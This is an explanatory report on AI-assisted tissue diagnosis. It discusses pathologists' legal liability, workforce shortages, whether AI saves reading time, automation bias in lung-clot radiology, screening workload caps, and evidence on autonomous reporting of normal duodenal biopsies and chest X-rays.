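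Professional bodies have clearer views on the pathologist's role than on liability. The Royal College of Pathologists wants a human expert to integrate the evidence, but in June 2026 it was still discussing responsibility for AI-assisted diagnosis. The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, holds them responsible for decisions they make with AI, as with any other technology. NICE's 2021 briefing *Paige Prostate for prostate cancer* describes the tool as intended for use in addition to standard care.

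The Consumer Protection Act 1987 still applies in Great Britain, and British patients can't rely on the new EU directive for tools sold there. The Act leaves open whether software supplied on its own counts as a product. The Law Commission of England and Wales began reviewing this area of law in 2025.

### A pathologist who follows wrong advice

No published court judgment appears to have dealt with a pathologist's use of AI output, so lawyers have to reason from ordinary negligence law and experiments with mock jurors.

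Suppose the software marks a small group of atrophic glands as cancer. The pathologist agrees and signs out a Grade Group 2 cancer without ordering immunohistochemistry. A surgeon removes the patient's prostate, and it contains no cancer.

Under the main test in England, from *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would accept what the doctor did as proper practice. Since *Bolitho* (1997), the court can reject that body's opinion if it has no logical basis. The pathologist in this example would probably lose. Atrophy is a well-known mimic of cancer, and the software's mark was not a reason to skip a stain for basal cells that could have resolved the doubt.

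Holm and colleagues describe a harder case. A junior doctor in a busy emergency department follows the hospital's instructions and consults an AI system that she believes is more accurate than the average heart specialist. It gives a 76% probability for one diagnosis, which fits the patient's symptoms. She starts the recommended treatment, but the patient has a rarer condition that makes the treatment dangerous. By the usual standard, she is negligent if a specialist would have decided correctly. But the hospital told her to trust the system and gave her little time, and overruling it may have felt like overruling a senior colleague. Holm and colleagues think most doctors who over-rely on AI in these circumstances are not negligent.

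That argument is weaker for a marked gland, which the pathologist can examine at high magnification, than for a risk score. It is stronger if the laboratory has told pathologists to spend less time on cases the software rates as low risk, because that instruction would be part of the cause.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected its advice. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting it gave the doctor no similar protection. Following AI therefore seems safest for a doctor when the advice matches what colleagues would do.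 The experiment concerned treatment, and a disputed pathology grade may have no obvious "standard" answer.

### A pathologist who overrules right advice

Suppose the software marks a cancer, but the pathologist dismisses the mark and reports benign tissue. Two years later the cancer has spread. The audit trail shows the mark, when the pathologist opened it, and the decision to dismiss it.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested a similar situation in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). They asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

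| What participants learned about AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50% | 64% |
| AI found the abnormality | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants judged it more harshly when the AI had been right. For the brain bleed, the share of participants who sided with the patient fell from 73% to about half when they were also told how often the AI raised false alarms. The size of these effects in court is uncertain, because real jurors would hear experts and discuss the case, and English judges decide negligence cases without a jury.

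*Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), an English case about cervical smears, suggests how a judge might reason about an AI flag. Women sued after screeners had reported their smears as negative. Although experts disagreed about what the slides showed, the Court of Appeal upheld the finding of negligence because a competent screener who was not sure that a smear was normal should not have reported it as negative. By analogy, an AI flag can create a doubt that a pathologist needs to resolve before calling the tissue benign, though it does not oblige them to diagnose cancer.

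In Articulate Pro, the software raised enough false flags that pathologists were often right to overrule it. A pathologist who dismissed a flag and recorded the reason, such as "basal cells present on p63", has a good defence even if a cancer later appears nearby. Without a recorded reason, they may struggle to show that they looked.

The mock jurors' reactions could also lead pathologists who fear being sued to order stains after every flag, because dismissing a flag leaves a dated record that wouldn't exist if the software had also missed the cancer. The extra stains would cancel out some of the savings that hospitals hope for.

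### Blame for systems that clinicians cannot inspect

Many people object that this arrangement makes clinicians take the blame for other people's decisions. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and an unprepared crew had to take over.

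A pathologist may have no say over which tool the laboratory buys, where the manufacturer sets the threshold for a flag, or how many cases arrive each day. They also cannot inspect the model. Holm and colleagues point out that anyone with access could trace every calculation in a neural network and still not have an explanation a person could understand. Companies may also keep the details secret. Reviews cited in *How, for whom, and in what contexts will artificial intelligence be adopted* list liability and loss of reputation among clinicians' concerns about AI.

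The objection is weaker when the pathologist can check the output against the slide. A pathologist can see that a marked gland has basal cells without understanding the neural network that marked it. The objection is much stronger for a risk score, and for unmarked tissue if workloads are set on the assumption that pathologists will trust the software.

Patients can also lose out. Suppose pathologists in a region miss 100 cancers a year without AI, and 20 of those patients can prove negligence. With accurate software the pathologists miss 50, but only four of those patients can prove negligence, because courts accept that it was reasonable to trust the software. Half as many patients are harmed, but the share who receive compensation falls from 20% to 8%. Holm and colleagues predict this kind of result if the law treats AI as mere advice and looks only for fault by the clinician.

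### Shared liability and no-fault compensation

Liability could be divided according to who could have prevented the error. The manufacturer would pay for a systematic flaw, the laboratory for failing to test the tool, and the pathologist for ignoring an obvious cancer. This is fairer to pathologists, and the new EU directive moves towards it by making manufacturers easier to sue. But someone still has to establish what went wrong. Holm and colleagues expect a hospital facing a claim to bring the manufacturer into the case, which would involve the patient in a complicated dispute between the two.

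Some lawyers have suggested treating the AI system as a legal person that patients could sue, with insurance to pay the damages. Holm and colleagues reject this, arguing that there is no sensible standard for judging a machine negligent. Two systems might each detect 97% of cases of a cancer but miss different ones. If one system misses a case that the other finds, this does not show that it fell below a reasonable standard.

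They prefer no-fault compensation, in which a fund pays patients for unexpected and harmful outcomes regardless of who was to blame. Governments and manufacturers could contribute, and the fund could recover money from a manufacturer whose design caused the harm. If a clinician had clearly breached their duty, the patient might still bring a negligence claim.

New Zealand has had a no-fault compensation scheme for all personal injuries since 1974. The scheme's staff gather the evidence, and injured people cannot sue for damages. From 1992 to 2005, patients had to prove medical error to qualify. After that requirement ended, more patients could get compensation and the scheme's cost rose. Critics of no-fault schemes fear that doctors and hospitals will take less care if nobody can sue them.

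Missed cancers would be difficult for such a fund. The patient already had the disease, so the fund would have to estimate how much harm the delay caused. It would also have to decide whether a miss is "unexpected" when the tool is labeled as missing 3% of cancers. Under no-fault compensation, the patient would not have to prove who was careless but would still have to prove that an earlier diagnosis would have made a difference.

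### What Dutch pathologists expected

Pathologists seem willing to accept responsibility for diagnoses made with AI. For *Integrating artificial intelligence in pathology* (2022), Drogt, Milota and colleagues interviewed 15 pathologists, seven laboratory technicians and two computer scientists at two Dutch university hospitals in 2020 and 2021. Most interviewees assumed that pathologists would remain ultimately responsible for the diagnosis, and several said they would be comfortable overruling AI.

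One pathologist compared AI to an autopilot, with the pathologist as the pilot who remains in charge. Another pointed to clinical chemists, who are responsible for the machines that analyse blood and cannot blame a badly calibrated machine for an error. The second comparison is about the laboratory's duty to test and maintain its equipment. It does not show that a pathologist who signs out cases in a large department should be responsible for calibration, which they may not control.

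Most participants did not think they needed to understand in detail how the software works. Some compared it to a telephone, which people trust because it works reliably. Others thought an explanation matters little when the software counts dividing cells, but more when it diagnoses a complex disease or predicts its course. One pathologist said colleagues should at least know how the tool was designed, so they could trace the source of an error.

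Drogt and colleagues caution that comparing AI to telephones and autopilots understates its complexity. They also warn that if departments wait until the software arrives to discuss responsibility, the burden will fall on the individuals who use it. They advise departments to start these discussions early and include technicians and, where appropriate, patients.

The interviews are weak evidence about how pathologists feel now. Both departments were already digital, half of the participants had helped to develop or validate AI, and most were talking about tools they expected rather than tools they used. Drogt and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not explore in depth what participants meant by responsibility, so a pathologist who accepted responsibility for checking a gland marked by AI was not necessarily agreeing to pay for a manufacturer's faulty update.

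## Whether AI-assisted review relieves heavy workloads

Pathologists can take responsibility for a diagnosis only if they have time to examine the case. Many have too little time, and hospitals hope AI will make each case quicker to report. The software can shorten some parts of the work, but it also adds work, especially when its findings differ from the pathologist's.

### Workforce and caseload

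In England, only 2% of hospital trusts met the ten-day target for tissue reports in the first seven months of 2025, down from 14% in 2020. These figures come from *Review 2026* (2026), which Lord Carter of Coles chaired for the Institute of Biomedical Science, the professional body for laboratory scientists. Vacancies for consultants (senior specialists) across all branches of pathology rose from the equivalent of 142 full-time posts in 2023–24 to 209 a year later.

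Vacancies are a poor measure of the shortage in histopathology, the branch of pathology that diagnoses disease from tissue. Hospitals often spend the salary for an empty post on outside reporting, and IBMS thinks they may now send out as much as 30% of the work. The 12% vacancy rate that IBMS gives for histopathology is also old, since the Royal College of Pathologists (2025) dates it to 2018. *Duodenal Biopsy Audit* cites 10.8% for 2021.

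Britain has no national count of pathology workload. According to the Royal College of Pathologists' *The pathology workforce*, histopathology requests have risen by about 4.5% a year since 2007, a rate that doubles them in 16 years. The number of consultants in England across all branches of pathology grew by only 2.3% a year between 2019 and 2025. In the College's 2025 *Workforce census*, 60% of consultants said they worked beyond their contracted hours in a typical week, and 54% of pathologists lacked the time to finish their daily workload.

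More doctors want to train in histopathology than the health service has places for. In 2025 there were 985 applications for 104 training posts, according to the Royal College of Pathologists. In 2023–24, up to 20 part-funded posts went unused because hospitals could not fund their share of the salary. A medical graduate takes eight to ten years to become a consultant, so even a large increase in training would bring little relief before the mid-2030s.

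The United States has more pathologists, but official counts vary widely. The National Center for Health Workforce Analysis' *State of the U.S. Health Care Workforce, 2025* (2025) lists 21,911 active pathologists in 2023, of whom 13,035 provided patient care. The lower figure excludes doctors without direct patient contact, so it may leave out pathologists who report cases every day but rarely meet a patient. The College of American Pathologists (CAP) has described a similar undercount in figures from the Association of American Medical Colleges, which stopped counting some doctors as pathologists once they had trained in a subspecialty. CAP warned that claims of a shortage based on those figures should be re-examined.

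Government projections still point to a shortage. *The physician shortage by specialty in 2038* (Becker's) reports that the supply of US pathologists is projected to meet 84% of demand in 2038. An earlier projection, cited by ASCP (2025), was that by 2037 supply would fall by 7%, demand would rise by 16%, and rural areas would have only a fifth of the pathologists they need.

Ethiopia has about 110 pathologists for more than 120 million people, according to Selamawit Tadesse Wendimagegn. "Constant Demand, Patchy Supply," in *The Pathologist*, gives a world average of 14 pathologists per million people and a US figure of 65. At the US ratio, Ethiopia would have about 7,800 pathologists.

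AI for slide images can currently do little for some of the places with the fewest pathologists. *Analysis of Anatomical pathology laboratory capabilities in eastern Democratic Republic of Congo* found only six laboratories in the region, often with one pathologist each, and more than 22 million people without access to cancer diagnosis. None of the laboratories had a slide scanner, and only one could do immunohistochemistry.

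### Whether errors rise with caseload

There is little direct evidence from tissue diagnosis that overworked pathologists make more mistakes, although it seems obvious that they would. Laboratories discover most errors only when someone reviews the case, and busy departments may review fewer cases. Comparing pathologists is also misleading, because those who report many cases may be more experienced or receive easier ones. A good study would have experts reread random cases that the same pathologists had reported on busy and quiet days, without knowing which were which.

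Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues (2015) asked five radiologists to read CT scans at their normal pace and then at about twice that pace. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at the normal pace and in 16 of 60 at the faster pace. The study was small, and being told to hurry in an experiment is unlike being tired after a long day. The same caution applies to the tumour cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which pathologists' estimates were somewhat less accurate under a ten-second countdown.

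These results make it plausible that heavy caseloads cause errors, but they do not show the caseload at which the risk starts to rise. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a pathologist who reads faster with AI can safely take on more cases.

### Which parts of a case AI shortens

A pathologist's work on a case includes more than looking at slides. AI can save time on each part of this work, but it can also add time.

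| Part of the work | Time AI can save | Time AI can add |
|---|---|---|
| Looking | Searching for small areas of cancer | Examining false flags |
| Measuring | Tumour length, cell counts, percentage of each pattern | Correcting the software's outlines |
| Ordering stains | Deciding which stains to order, or ordering them in advance | Ordering stains to settle a flag |
| Consulting | Asking a colleague about a doubtful area | Asking a colleague about a disagreement |
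| Writing | Filling in the report | Checking each line against its source |

AI can probably save the largest share of time on measuring, because counting cells by hand is slow and roughly checking the software's count is quick. It saves less time on looking at slides. In the lung pathology trial by Guo and colleagues, AI cut the median reading time by 19 seconds, which would save a pathologist reading 40 such cases a day about 13 minutes.

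Ordering a stain takes the pathologist a minute or two, but the result may not arrive until the next day, so stains mainly affect how long the patient waits. Articulate Pro reported fewer stains at all three hospitals and shorter turnaround at one, but these results do not show how many minutes of work the software saved pathologists.

Some of pathologists' workload is administrative, and software that reads slides does not reduce it. In the Royal College of Pathologists' *Workforce census spotlight 1*, administration (19%) was about as common a reason for working extra hours as clinical duties (17%).

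### Calculating the time saved

The average time that AI saves on a case is:

time saved = unaided time − assisted reading time − (share of cases with a disagreement × time to settle each one)

In a hypothetical example, a prostate biopsy takes 12 minutes to review without AI and nine with it, and each disagreement with the AI takes the pathologist another ten minutes to settle.

| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
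|---|---|---|
| Unaided time | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Assisted reading time | 9 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Share of cases with a disagreement | 5% | 40% |
| Average time on disagreements, per case | 0.5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Time saved per case | 2.5 minutes | −1 minute |

Over 20 cases, the pathologist saves 50 minutes in the first situation and loses 20 in the second, although the software speeds up reading equally in both. The pathologist breaks even when the share of cases with disagreements equals the reading time saved per case divided by the time spent on each disagreement, here 3 / 10, or 30%. In the second-read phase of Articulate Pro, pathologists adjudicated 41% of cases.

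A department also has to count the colleague's time. If each disagreement takes five minutes of a second pathologist's day, it uses 15 minutes of staff time in total, and the break-even point drops to 20%. The calculation should include only the time the software adds, not second opinions the pathologist would have requested anyway.

A second read adds to the reading time, so the formula normally gives a negative result for it even without disagreements.

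The time saved can also look larger because pathologists are checking less. If they accept whatever the software suggests, they spend almost no time investigating disagreements. A laboratory that measures time savings should therefore also measure errors in the same cases.

### The BRAVE reader study

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both in *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility*. They tested BRAVE, a breast pathology model they had developed, in a crossover study in which eight pathologists each read cases with and without AI. The pathologists made 3,824 readings of needle biopsies, frozen sections and surgically removed tissue.

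Average balanced accuracy, which weights common and rare diagnostic categories equally, rose from 88.5% to 95.1% with AI. Xu and colleagues also report that pathologists worked more efficiently, were more confident and agreed with one another more often. Because accuracy also rose, the gain in efficiency is unlikely to have come from carelessness.

Crossover studies normally stop timing when the pathologist gives an answer, so the result covers only part of the work on a case. In a hospital, the pathologist may still have to wait for a stain, discuss a disagreement and write the report. A department could find out whether the software saves time overall by logging all the work on a sample of cases, including colleagues' time, before and after introducing it.

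### What happens to the time saved

A pathologist who saves half an hour a day might spend it on difficult cases, teach a trainee or go home on time. The department might instead give that pathologist more cases. Most pathologists have no fixed limit on their work, because they have to report whatever tissue clinicians send.

Growth in demand would soon use up a modest time saving. If AI reduced the time per case by 10%, the same pathologists could report about 11% more cases. With requests rising by 4.5% a year, demand would absorb that extra capacity in less than two and a half years. A 20% reduction in time per case would cover about five years of growth.

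British hospitals could first use any time AI saves to bring outsourced cases back in-house. IBMS regards outsourcing as harmful in the long run because it shrinks the permanent staff who train new pathologists. The money now spent on outside reporting might then pay for posts. But if a hospital leaves posts vacant because it has the software, the remaining pathologists may be as busy as before.

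American practices have a financial reason to cut staff. In a survey by CAP (2026), 71% of practices said lower payments had harmed them over the previous two years. Of these, 18% had reduced their number of pathologists and 26% reported slower turnaround. A practice under this pressure may use AI to manage with fewer people.

Saving time on easy cases can also make a pathologist's day more tiring. Suppose a pathologist used to report 30 straightforward biopsies and ten difficult ones each day. If AI halves the time spent on the straightforward ones and the department fills the gap with the same mix of cases, the pathologist will work the same hours but report more than ten difficult biopsies a day.

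### AI for lung clots

Radiologists have used AI long enough for studies to show how workloads can change over several years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large US health system who read 117,063 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The health system introduced AI software at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and displays an orange alert with a heat map.

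The average number of these scans per radiologist rose from 5.3 to 10.4 a month. Patient death rates hardly changed, and the average time from a doctor's request to the diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that AI improved the workflow, for example by sorting the queue or making negative scans quicker to handle.

The near doubling is weaker evidence of faster work than it seems, because the total number of scans rose by only 16%. If both figures cover the same period, about 40% fewer radiologists must have been reading these scans in an average month. The hospitals may have concentrated the work among fewer people for reasons unrelated to AI. Ten scans a month is also a small part of a radiologist's job, so the study cannot show whether total workload rose. The 3.6 hours include the patient's wait for the scan and the delay before a radiologist reads it,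 so they are a poor measure of how long radiologists spent looking at the images.

Over the same years, radiologists became more willing to accept the AI's findings. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed in only 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

One explanation is that radiologists learned to trust the alerts. They could compare each alert with the scan and with what later happened to the patient, and they may have found that they had been too sceptical. The other explanation is automation bias, meaning that they gradually stopped checking the alerts properly. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues accept that either could be responsible.

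The published rejection rates do not show whether radiologists became more accurate, because the right rate depends on how many alerts were false. If 12 in every 100 were false, radiologists who rejected 30 in the first year must have dismissed at least 18 real clots, and the later fall in rejections was an improvement. If 30 in every 100 were false, radiologists who later rejected only 12 must have accepted at least 18 false alarms, and some patients would have taken blood thinners they did not need.

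Other results from the study do not settle the question. Radiologists who hovered over about a quarter of the alerts to preview them agreed with the AI's positive findings most often, in 91% of cases. The rate was 81% both for those who rarely previewed alerts and for those who often did. Those who rarely did may have been ignoring the software, and those who often did may have been checking it closely, so agreement alone is a poor guide to how carefully someone works. Repeat scans within 30 days are not a much better test, because treatment can dissolve a real clot.

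An independent panel could distinguish the two explanations by rereading a sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the AI output. Pathology departments that monitor a tool this way should start in its first months of use, because without an early sample they could not tell later whether checking had weakened.

### The cap on cervical smears

American regulators already limit how much one person may read with a machine's help. In the 1980s, newspapers reported that overworked staff at some laboratories were missing cancers on cervical smears. Congress responded with the 1988 law behind the CLIA rules. Under these rules, no one may screen more than 100 smear slides in 24 hours, and anyone who reads that many must take at least eight hours to do it. The 100 slides are a maximum rather than a target, and each laboratory must set a personal limit for every screener based on their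 performance and review it at least every six months.

Automated screening complicated how slides are counted toward a screener's workload. One widely used system scans the slide and picks the 22 small fields most likely to contain abnormal cells. The screener examines these and, if any look suspicious, goes through the whole slide. The FDA advises counting a slide as half if the screener looks only at the machine's fields, as one if they read the whole slide without them, and as one and a half if they do both.

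If a full review of a slide takes 1 unit of time, reviewing the selected fields takes 0.5. Every slide has its selected fields reviewed and some then need a full review, so the average time per slide is 0.5 plus the share of slides that need a full review.

| Slides that need a full review | Average count per slide | Most slides allowed in a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 200 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 166 |
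| 30% | 0.8 | 125 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 100 |

The machine increases the number of slides a person may read only if fewer than half need a full review. But the rule also lets screeners read more slides when they order few full reviews, whether they do so because the slides are normal or because they are in a hurry.

The workload limit may also be too high. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) found that accuracy fell significantly when screeners used this kind of system to read more than 100 slides a day, a pace the rules allow. A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology later recommended that laboratories average no more than 70 slides per screener per day. It also recommended that screeners fully review at least 15% of machine-read slides, which makes it harder to save time by skipping checks.

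Rules for smear screening are still changing to account for new technology. Newitt reports that the College of American Pathologists revised its accreditation requirements for smears in December 2025 to cover digital image platforms.

### Whether tissue diagnosis needs a cap

A similar cap would protect pathologists from managers who use any time saved to assign more cases. It would also help pathologists examine every slide in full, as the FDA assumes they do.

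But tissue cases vary much more than smears. A pathologist may need a few seconds for a slide of normal skin and half an hour for a rare tumour, so a limit of 100 slides would be too strict for some lists and too generous for others. A slide limit also wouldn't count the time pathologists spend attending multidisciplinary meetings, teaching and examining surgical specimens by eye.

A limit based on expected time would suit tissue better. IBMS already compares laboratories by weighted activity, which adjusts the number of tests for effort and complexity. A department could weight its cases similarly and set a daily maximum for each pathologist. It should give AI-assisted cases the same weight as unaided ones until its own records show that the software saves time without adding errors. Cases where the pathologist and the software disagree should count for more, as fully reviewed smears do.

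A limit would cause problems wherever no one is available to read the remaining cases. English hospitals that already miss their reporting targets would have to send out more work or let patients wait longer. In Ethiopia, with about one pathologist for every million people, some patients might get no diagnosis at all.

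## Whether some reports could be issued without a pathologist's review

Limiting the number of cases each pathologist reads protects the quality of the work but can leave some tissue unread. With autonomous reporting, the laboratory would instead issue some reports on the AI output alone, and no pathologist would examine the slides. The FDA has authorised tools for finding cancer on tissue slides, but none for use in this way. The proposals closest to being used in practice concern biopsies that are very likely to be normal.

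### The case for autonomous reporting

Biopsies of the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, are good candidates for reporting without a pathologist's review because so few contain cancer. In *Duodenal Biopsy Audit* (2025), Shenoy, James and colleagues analysed the reports on all 6,245 duodenal biopsies that a Cambridge hospital received in 18 months. Pathologists had called 73.8% of them normal, and another 8.8% showed changes linked to coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. Only 40 biopsies (0.64%) contained cancer or flat dysplasia, a precancerous change. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that software that recognises only normal tissue and coeliac disease could reduce pathologists' work on these biopsies by up to 80%. The software would send all other biopsies to a pathologist.

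Supporters say that delay itself harms patients. Duodenal biopsies often wait because laboratories consider them low-risk, and patients with coeliac disease go untreated in the meantime. Few English hospital trusts meet the ten-day target for tissue reports. Radiology has the same problem. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK had waited more than 30 days for a report. They argue that autonomous reporting would reassure healthy patients sooner and give radiologists more time for the rest.

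Supporters also argue that software already matches experts on narrow tasks. El-Khoury and Zaatari (2025), in *The Rise of AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, cite a 2016 competition to find breast cancer in lymph nodes. The best algorithm had an AUC of 0.994, while 11 pathologists working under time pressure averaged 0.810.

Finally, supporters doubt that human review adds much. David Gibbs, who directs a pathology network in south-west England, makes a related point in the panel discussion *Can Technology Make Pathology More Human?* (Bristow, 2026). He expects pathologists to rely more on AI if workloads keep rising, because they have little alternative, even if they still sign every report. Review gives patients little protection if the pathologist approves almost everything.

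By a rough calculation, rereading the biopsies that software has cleared could take more than 200 hours for each missed case of cancer or flat dysplasia caught. At the Cambridge rate, 10,000 duodenal biopsies would include 64 such cases. Suppose the software clears 5,000 of the biopsies and misses 3% of the 64 cases, or about two. In the small breast-screening experiment on automation bias, readers using AI found 39% of the cancers that the AI had missed. If pathologists did equally well, rereading all 5,000 cleared biopsies would catch 0.75 of the missed cases on average. At two minutes per biopsy, the rereading would take about 167 hours. It would also catch some missed coeliac disease and infections, but a short-staffed department might help more patients by using those hours to work through its backlog.

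### What the 80% figure leaves out

Shenoy and colleagues did not test any software. Their 80% figure is roughly the share of biopsies that pathologists had called normal or coeliac, so software could reach it only by recognising nearly all of those biopsies. The team is developing such a tool to assist pathologists at first, and hopes it will eventually be fully automated.

The share of biopsies automated is also a poor measure of the work saved, because normal biopsies are quick to read. If a normal or coeliac biopsy takes two minutes to read and any other takes eight, automating 83 of every 100 biopsies would save 166 of 302 minutes, or 55% of the reading time.

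Diagnosing coeliac disease may be harder to automate than the audit implies. In a study that Shenoy and colleagues cite, pairs drawn from a group of 17 British and Norwegian pathologists disagreed 20% of the time about whether a biopsy was normal, coeliac or indeterminate. The coeliac group also includes 20 biopsies from patients whose disease had not responded to treatment, and the researchers consider such cases unsafe to automate in the near future.

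The 0.64% figure for cancer and precancer leaves out 116 adenomas, benign growths that can become cancerous. Including them raises the share to 2.5%. Duodenal biopsies are still much better suited to autonomous reporting than prostate biopsies. In the second-read phase of Articulate Pro, Browning and colleagues found cancer or ASAP in about one in five of the prostate cases the software had not flagged.

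El-Khoury and Zaatari consider a more radical, hypothetical workflow in which laboratory staff prepare and scan the tissue, and the doctor who requested the biopsy questions an AI system about the images. The system drafts a report, and that doctor decides whether to order more tests and makes the final diagnosis. They list speed, lower costs and more consistent diagnoses as advantages. But the doctor making the final check would not be trained in pathology, and they ask whether such a doctor could challenge the AI. They think this model is unlikely soon but increasingly plausible in the long term.

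### Software that clears normal chest X-rays

Radiology already has a product for autonomous reporting. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, removes chest X-rays from the radiologist's worklist when it classifies them as normal with high confidence. It has European certification for this use, according to Sectra (2026), the Swedish company that bought Oxipit this year.

British hospitals cannot let a certified AI product issue X-ray reports without human review because, as Nash and colleagues explain, the UK's rules on medical radiation require a human to sign off every report. Those rules do not cover biopsies, which involve no radiation, but they show that certifying a product does not make its use legal everywhere.

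Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of software that separates normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. On average, the software detected 97.8% of abnormal X-rays. The table compares four of the larger studies, using counts that the reviewers mostly reconstructed from published accuracy figures.

| Study location | X-rays | Cleared as normal | Abnormal X-rays missed | Negative predictive value |
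|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow | 575,549 | 54.8% | 290 of 260,348 (0.1%) | 99.9% |
| United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 749 of 19,632 (3.8%) | 99.9% |
| India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 of 3,033 (33.3%) | 99.9% |
| Singapore | 20,944 | 28.6% | 299 of 12,711 (2.4%) | 95.0% |

The Indian software missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, yet 99.9% of those it cleared were normal (its negative predictive value), because very few people in that study had anything wrong. The Singapore software missed a much smaller share but had a lower negative predictive value. Similarly, software that called every duodenal biopsy free of cancer and flat dysplasia would be right 99.4% of the time, even though it would miss every case. A laboratory should therefore ask what share of cancers a tool misses before it looks at the negative predictive value.

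The Moscow result looks like the best evidence for autonomous reporting, but it needs checking. The reconstructed counts include no false alarms among 315,201 normal X-rays, which would be extraordinary. In the same counts, 45% of the X-rays are abnormal, although the reviewers, Vasilev and colleagues, give a usual range of 1% to 20%. The reviewers also carried out the Moscow study. They conclude that the technology is ready for clinical use, but only two of the 11 studies they reviewed were prospective.

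### The case for expert review

In February 2026, the College of American Pathologists told a US House subcommittee that AI systems "cannot provide a medical diagnosis" and that a physician has to review and approve the result. Its *Statement for the Record* (2026) says, "AI tools make predictions. Pathologists make diagnoses." A news item on its website, *CAP highlights pathologist oversight and patient safety in AI adoption*, also says that the final diagnosis must remain with pathologists.

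The College reasons that a licensed physician has to combine the tissue with laboratory results and the patient's history to make a diagnosis, and that AI is one more source of information. It also warns that developers design commercial tools to flag anything that might matter, so accepting every flag would lead to overdiagnosis and unnecessary treatment. This is a good reason for a pathologist to review positive results, but a weaker reason to review negative ones, because a tool that flags almost anything suspicious should miss less. The College represents pathologists, who have a professional interest in the outcome, and its statement includes no error rates for AI working alone or with a pathologist.

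Clinical context can matter even when the tissue is normal. Nash and colleagues point out that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan despite a normal chest X-ray. Similarly, if a patient has a visible mass in the duodenum and a normal biopsy, the needle or forceps may have missed the tumour. A pathologist who reads the request form would notice the mismatch.

Shenoy and colleagues suggest that software could search request forms for words such as "jaundice", "mass" or "bleeding" and send those biopsies to a pathologist. Because this check does not depend on the image, it could catch a cancer that the image software missed. But doctors do not always fill in the form. Among 227 biopsies with one non-specific finding, 23 arrived with no clinical information. The search also would not identify giardiasis, a parasitic infection, because its request forms tend to contain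 the same words as those for coeliac disease.

An AI tool's errors could also affect far more patients than one pathologist's. Cambridge sees about four duodenal lymphomas a year. If 50 similar hospitals used a tool that missed half of all lymphomas, it would miss about 100 a year, while a pathologist with the same weakness would miss one or two at most. Shenoy and colleagues propose watching for unexpected changes in the proportion of each diagnosis, but a single hospital would see only about two fewer lymphoma diagnoses a year, which could easily be due to chance.

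Once found, a software error is easier to correct than a pathologist's. The manufacturer can fix it for every hospital, and laboratories can run the new version on stored images to find the patients affected. To find the patients affected by a pathologist's past errors, someone has to reread the slides.

Accountability is also unresolved. Nash and colleagues note that manufacturers usually state in their instructions that the health professional is responsible for decisions made with AI, which makes little sense if no professional saw the image. Requiring a signature from a pathologist who did not examine the slide would give patients someone to blame without making them any safer. It would be fairer for the hospital and the manufacturer to agree on who pays for errors before issuing any autonomous reports.

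### Diseases absent from training

Most diagnostic software learns from labelled examples of each disease. If a biopsy shows a disease that was not in those examples, the software may classify the tissue as normal or as the wrong disease. Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this problem for stomach and colon biopsies in *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*. In their data, the ten most common findings accounted for about 90% of cases, and the other 10% included 56 different diseases.

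They trained a model on only the common findings and tissue from other organs, such as the prostate and liver, which stood in for unusual disease. The model learned to separate common stomach or colon tissue from everything else. It scores each small patch of a new slide for how unusual it looks. The slide's score is the average score of the highest-scoring tenth of its patches.

The model ranked slides with rare diseases above common ones with an AUC of 0.95 for the stomach and 0.91 for the colon, although its training data included none of the rare diseases. It did best on cancers, including lymphomas and melanomas that had spread from the skin. At a hospital in Munich with a different scanner, the AUC was about the same for the stomach but fell to 0.86 for the colon.

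The share of biopsies the model could clear depends on how many rare diseases it is allowed to miss. The last column leaves out two conditions that the model could not recognise: pseudomelanosis coli, a harmless brown discolouration, and intestinal spirochaetosis, a bacterial infection that pathologists usually need special stains to see.

| Rare cases the model must detect | Stomach biopsies cleared | Colon biopsies cleared | Colon, without the two conditions |
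|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.2% | 4.2% | 22.3% |
| 99% | 51.9% | 5.0% | 49.5% |
| 95% | 72.9% | 38.2% | 85.2% |

These results partly address the objection about rare diseases, since software can recognise that tissue looks unusual without having learned the disease. But they show how far a tool could fall short of the 80% in the duodenal audit. Frederick Klauschen, one of the researchers, estimates in LMU's *AI in medicine* that AI could diagnose a quarter to a third of cases automatically.

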